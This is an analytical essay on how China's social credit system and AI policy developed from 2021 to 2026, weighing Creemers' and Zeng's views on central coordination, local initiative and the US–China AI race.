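Social credit has become less like the popular story. In December 2020 the central government limited blacklisting to severe violations and threatened to abolish local schemes that didn't comply. Rongcheng made its points scheme voluntary, and German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more. Sesame Credit still exists but does little. The court's blacklist has lasted, with about nine million people on it. The China Story attributes this to the fact that a single institution with a clear remit runs it, which is what one would expect if divided authority was the main problem elsewhere.

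Creemers expected a national Social Credit Law to clean up the local schemes, with a public draft by early 2021. The NDRC did not publish a draft until November 2022. The China Story wrote that it looked as if the agency had asked every government body for its thoughts and pasted them into one document, much as Creemers had said of the AI plan. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* (2026) still listed the law as not enacted in January 2026. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 34 bills for debate and others for preparation, but not the social credit law. Creemers was right that Beijing would rein in the local schemes, but it has done so without the law.

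Beijing is still trying to unify the social credit system. When the NDRC issued 23 new measures in March 2025, it admitted that rules were inconsistent and that agencies shared too little information, according to the government website gov.cn. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) calls for government ratings of companies to use four grades, from A to D. A company with a D overall can't get an A from its industry regulator. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to clear away local company ratings that ignore the national rules. The law firm CMS (2026) says that companies still have no single total score, though it expects one eventually.

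Creemers thought it unlikely that social credit would take in privately generated data, but The China Story reports that some more recent trials of a risk index for companies have used social media comments about the companies. Regulators use the index to decide how often to inspect a company and don't attach formal punishments to it.

China still has no national social credit score for individuals, and local governments continue to write their own rules. In June 2026 the legislature of Chaoyang, a city in the northeastern province of Liaoning, passed the *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (2026), which cover people as well as companies.

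## 2021–2026: central control, local governments and the AI race

Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist, argues that China's AI policy, like its social credit schemes, began locally before Beijing had a national plan. In Zeng's view, the central government mostly recognised these local projects and upgraded them into a national plan. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, counts 20 AI plans that 14 provinces announced in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued the AIDP. All 14 announced further plans afterwards, but many of these were old plans under new names. Provinces that seemed to be following Beijing's lead could get central support for what they were already doing.

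Creemers's best evidence against central coordination is that local targets for the core AI industry added up to more than double the national one. Eleven provinces and cities set 2020 targets totalling 344 billion yuan, led by Shanghai with 100 billion, while the national target was 150 billion. That total excludes the other 20 provincial-level governments, and one estimate put the whole industry at only 57 billion yuan in 2019. If Beijing had been coordinating the provinces, it would presumably have divided the national target among them. Instead they offered tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies to attract the same companies and engineers. In 2018 at least eight local governments held AI conferences and competed to get the same few internet bosses to attend.

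Companies took advantage of the confusion. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to collect subsidies. That figure is too high to take literally, but a loose definition of AI is also a problem for Zeng's own count, because it makes early AI plans easy to find. One of his examples, a Guangdong plan for "intelligent manufacturing" announced in February 2016, came before the AIDP, but the State Council had already promoted intelligent manufacturing in Made in China 2025, its industrial plan of May 2015.

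Zeng also concludes that China's AI is much less threatening than foreigners suppose, since the people who develop it want profits or local growth and have little awareness of geopolitics. This doesn't follow, because a country can compete without being coordinated. American AI companies are fierce rivals, but that doesn't mean the United States isn't competing with China. Zeng himself quotes Xi describing AI as a way to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". He may be right to treat geopolitical influence as secondary to economic growth, but it is still a goal.

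### Creemers' review

Zeng developed the argument in a short book, *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*, which Creemers reviewed for The China Quarterly in 2023. Creemers agrees that foreigners wrongly assume China's AI policy is centralised and top-down, and he finds Zeng's case that it is decentralised convincing. But he objects that Zeng is too tempted to treat top-down and bottom-up as an "either/or binary". He argues that large Chinese policies often develop through "call and response" between the centre and the localities, so whether a policy looks top-down or bottom-up depends on the period one looks at.

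The Guangdong plan shows why this is a better description. Who appears to lead depends on the year in which an account begins. Beijing appears to lead and the provinces to respond if it begins in 2017, but the provinces appear to lead if it begins in 2016, and Beijing does again if it begins in 2015.

Creemers adds that AI became a top political priority only in the second half of the 2010s and that digital policy in general was becoming more centralised, so it "remains to be seen how future-proof" Zeng's argument will be. This also qualifies Creemers' own position, because much of his case against the techno-authoritarian framing rests on divided authority.

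He also reports Zeng's claim that Chinese leaders have "securitized" AI, meaning they present it as a matter of national security to win popular support. They invoke the "century of humiliation" by foreign powers and current anxiety about the United States. The United States and its allies now treat China as a security problem in turn, which discourages investors and skilled people from entering Chinese AI. If Zeng is right, talk of a race harms the economic growth that he thinks Beijing mainly wants. Creemers would have liked the book to cover private companies more, since they hold the vast majority of data on Chinese citizens and have not readily shared it with the central authorities.

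Creemers writes of the AI race that "if this is a race, it is only just getting under way". Many uses of AI were still at an early stage in 2023, or unreliable. But he opens the review by calling China's rise in digital technology arguably the most important cause of its worsening relations with the United States, and he notes that Chinese policy documents state an ambition to lead the world in AI.

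### Ambition and execution in the "smart state"

*The Emergence of China's Smart State*, a 2023 open-access book edited by Creemers, Straton Papagianneas and Adam Knight, examines how far the Chinese government has achieved its digital goals. Papagianneas and Knight's chapter on the courts, "The Stumbling Smart State", illustrates the difficulties. According to Zhang's 2024 review of the book, they describe how provincial high courts pioneered AI tools with companies such as Alibaba and iFlytek, local courts adapted the tools to their own circumstances, and central authorities later redesigned them. Papagianneas and Knight worry that China lacks a coherent legal framework for these experiments, which makes them less credible, and they argue that the technology can't replace a judge's discretion.

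In her chapter on high-tech industry in the provinces, Genia Kostka writes that some projects failed because the state did not keep investing in them. A new industry may need money for many years, but local leaders competing for promotion want results sooner. In a separate handbook chapter, Kostka (2023, *Digital governance in China*) calls the difference between Beijing's plans and selective local practice a "digital implementation gap". Local discretion can also work well. In the smart state book, Yujing Tan attributes Shenzhen's success in upgrading its industry to good relations between officials and companies.

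Creemers was documenting centralisation while his co-editors were documenting fragmentation. His chapter with Jamie Horsley traces the rise of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. New regulators in China have often lacked authority, but this one rose rapidly because the central Party-state gave it resources, and because the growth of online content and the need to protect users' data gave it work to do. Zhang doubts that it has overtaken the Central Propaganda Department or the NDRC in practice.

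### The platform crackdown and the state's claim on companies

In late 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant, the company behind Sesame Credit, and a wider campaign against internet platforms followed. Creemers discussed the campaign in an undated interview with Kalavinka Advisors, probably from early 2024, since he expected the European Union's AI Act to come into force by that summer. He thought the campaign, like the AIDP, had several purposes. The government wanted to keep the financial system stable, tighten rules on competition and data, support its new industrial policy and limit exposure to geopolitical risk. It was also responding to concern about working conditions and children.

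Creemers thought the new rules would stay, although the government recognised that it had imposed them too disruptively. When draft rules on online games threatened companies' earnings, the companies protested and the authorities dismissed the senior official responsible. Officials also softened the rules on sending data abroad. He expected "a difference of tone, if less one of substance".

The crackdown suggests that Beijing can coordinate. Agencies with different responsibilities acted against the same group of companies in the same period, which would be hard without strong backing from the top. But the government has also changed direction repeatedly. Singer and Sheehan describe phases in which Beijing encouraged the AI industry after 2017, tightened control from about 2020, and loosened it again when ChatGPT showed how far behind Chinese companies were. The political scientist Daniela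 Stockmann told Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, that such swings have been smaller under Xi than under his predecessor, Hu Jintao. Beijing can turn a whole industry around, but it doesn't seem to be following a fixed blueprint from 2017.

Creemers said that Chinese companies are expected to support the government's goals in a Times Higher Education article on how universities and businesses work together on AI. Leiden University reported the remark in March 2025. Zeng puts more weight on profit, and on interests that differ from the country's. The two accounts are compatible, since an expectation is looser than an order and a company may profit by meeting it.

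Ting Luo, Stockmann's co-author, told Hendrix that companies and the Chinese state need each other. Companies want investment, resources and data from the state, while officials "don't know how to run a company" and need the companies' expertise. Luo and Stockmann therefore reject a command-and-control reading of Chinese digital policy. But Luo also says the state needs these companies to help it win what it sees as an AI race. She evidently thinks China can compete hard without a simple chain of command.

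### Technical standards and the hype cycle

Creemers gives a "prosaic" explanation for China's growing role in technical standards, which let different makers' equipment work together. European governments often see this role as a power grab, but he points out that a company can earn substantial income when a standard includes its patents, and that China would need to quadruple its income per person to be as prosperous as Western Europe. This is a good reason to doubt that every standards proposal is a geopolitical move. However, a government could want both royalties and influence, and a standard that earns money for a Chinese company also makes its foreign customers more dependent on Chinese technology.

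In the same interview he said that generative AI was in "a bit of a hype cycle", and he was confident that much of the doomsaying would prove unfounded. The first remark is now out of date, because generative AI has become far more capable and widely used since early 2024, and Beijing has built a national economic policy around it. The second is harder to judge because he didn't say which predictions he meant. He has since sounded more worried. Leiden University quotes him telling CNN, about the Chinese video generator Seedance 2.0, "The more capable these apps become, the more potentially harmful they become".

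### How far Beijing coordinates AI

The AI+ initiative is the most important test of whether policy has become more centralised. The premier announced it in March 2024, and the State Council issued detailed guidelines in August 2025. These set national targets for the adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Ministries and provinces must turn the guidelines into their own programmes.

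The order of events fits "call and response" very well. The city of Beijing published its own AI+ action plan in July 2024, four months after the premier's announcement and a year before the State Council's guidelines. A researcher who compared only the two plans would conclude that the centre had followed the city. Local governments could also inflate their results against the targets, because officials can count smart devices in several ways. A government under pressure to report 70 percent will be tempted to choose a generous method, as provinces could when they valued their "AI industry" in 2020.

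AI+ also fits a wider pattern in Chinese industrial policy. In *Industrial policy and technology linkages*, Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026) argue that the state concentrates its support on the links between old and new industries. When a traditional manufacturer adopts a new technology, it becomes more competitive, and the young companies that sell the technology get their first large market. On this account, Chinese plans may list many sectors partly to encourage such links. In 2017 Creemers attributed the breadth of the AIDP to many separate problems and many ministries to please, and both explanations may be true.

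Funding has also become more centralised. The AIDP came with no new fund and relied on existing ones, many of them local. In early 2025 the government set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. Luo sees this as a repeat of the state's earlier internet investment fund, with officials again picking winners such as Huawei. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes Beijing as betting that "state-directed capital can pick the winners". But the national fund is less than eight times the size of the one that a single Nanjing development zone had set up by 2018, so local money probably still matters a great deal.

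AI development in China is dispersed, but one central regulator controls public release. Companies generally have to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them to the public. The agency counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. That is too many to all come from a few chosen national champions, so China's AI development is hardly a single national project.

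Creemers was therefore right to doubt that Zeng's argument would last unchanged. Beijing now sets more of the direction, provides more of the money and controls access to the market, and the 2026 planning law should give it more power. Local governments and companies still decide much of what people build. The older claim that Chinese AI policy is fragmented remains true of execution, but it now describes less accurately how the leadership sets priorities.

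### Whether China is in a race

Creemers' remark that a race was only just getting under way is now out of date. At the end of 2026, the strongest public AI models are still American, but the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind them. Kynge's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Chinese models are catching up with their American rivals. In 2017, the State Council complained that China had far too few top researchers. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, with Peking and Tsinghua universities ranked highest.

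Creemers' comments on chips have held up better. He told Kalavinka Advisors that American export controls might speed up Chinese progress. As long as Chinese manufacturers could buy the best foreign chips, they had little reason to support domestic suppliers. Once Huawei lost access, other companies had to assume that they might be next. He warned that catching up would be hard, because the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had needed decades and billions to reach their positions. But Chinese companies might find "alternative technical paths", and he did not doubt the state's political will or resources.

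In June 2026 a supercomputer in Shenzhen called LineShine ranked first in the world, the first Chinese machine to do so since 2017. Semafor's *Chinese supercomputer declared world's fastest* (2026) reports that it is about 20 percent faster than the American El Capitan and uses standard microprocessors instead of the specialist graphics chips in most supercomputers. That looks like one of the alternative paths Creemers had in mind. The result is weaker evidence about AI, because the ranking measures speed at scientific calculation and developers mostly train large models on graphics chips or similar processors. It also doesn't show that export controls caused the advance, since China was building record-setting supercomputers before the controls existed.

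Some critics of the race framing accept that China is catching up but argue that the two countries want different things. They say Americans are trying to build AGI, while Beijing wants useful AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. The AI+ initiative supports this view, since its headline targets concern adoption and don't require China to have the best model. Creemers made a similar point in 2017 when he stressed the AIDP's domestic purposes.

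However, whether China and the United States have different goals depends on which American goal is meant. If it is AGI, the Chinese government and American companies may well be aiming at different things, although Alibaba's chief executive told investors in February 2025 that AGI was his company's main objective. But David Sacks described the goal as a world that runs on American technology, and that conflicts directly with China's goals. China can want AI for domestic reasons and still compete for foreign users, and when a developer in Brazil or Indonesia builds on a free Chinese model, an American company loses a potential customer.

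Chinese writers close to the government also discuss the rivalry. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, who is in frequent contact with officials at the NDRC and several ministries, titled a September 2025 essay "Sino-US Strategic Competition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". The English translation, Di (2025), *China's AI Strategy*, takes its subtitle from Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". One scholar's essay isn't state policy, but this one makes it hard to treat the competition as an American invention.

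Creemers' recent comments in the Dutch press also put more weight on rivalry and self-reliance than his 2017 brief did. Leiden University lists interviews in which he said that China "is building economic independence", that its leadership wants its own chip industry, and that Xi "reacts almost in real time to Trump". He described DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable AI model startled American investors in January 2025, as departing from the American approach. These comments are consistent with his claim that Chinese plans have many domestic aims. One listed interview is headlined "China uses foreign countries for domestic programme", which suggests that he sees foreign policy partly as a means to those aims.

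The contest now extends to international rules. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, the WAICO of Kynge's title, and Kynge writes that Beijing wants to set the rules for how people use AI. Creemers' explanation of technical standards doesn't cover this, because a governance body doesn't generate patent royalties. He had discussed governance separately in the Kalavinka interview, where he saw "little or no interaction" between China and Western states and expected no comprehensive global regime in the foreseeable future. A Chinese-led organisation is consistent with that forecast, unless the United States and its allies decide to join.
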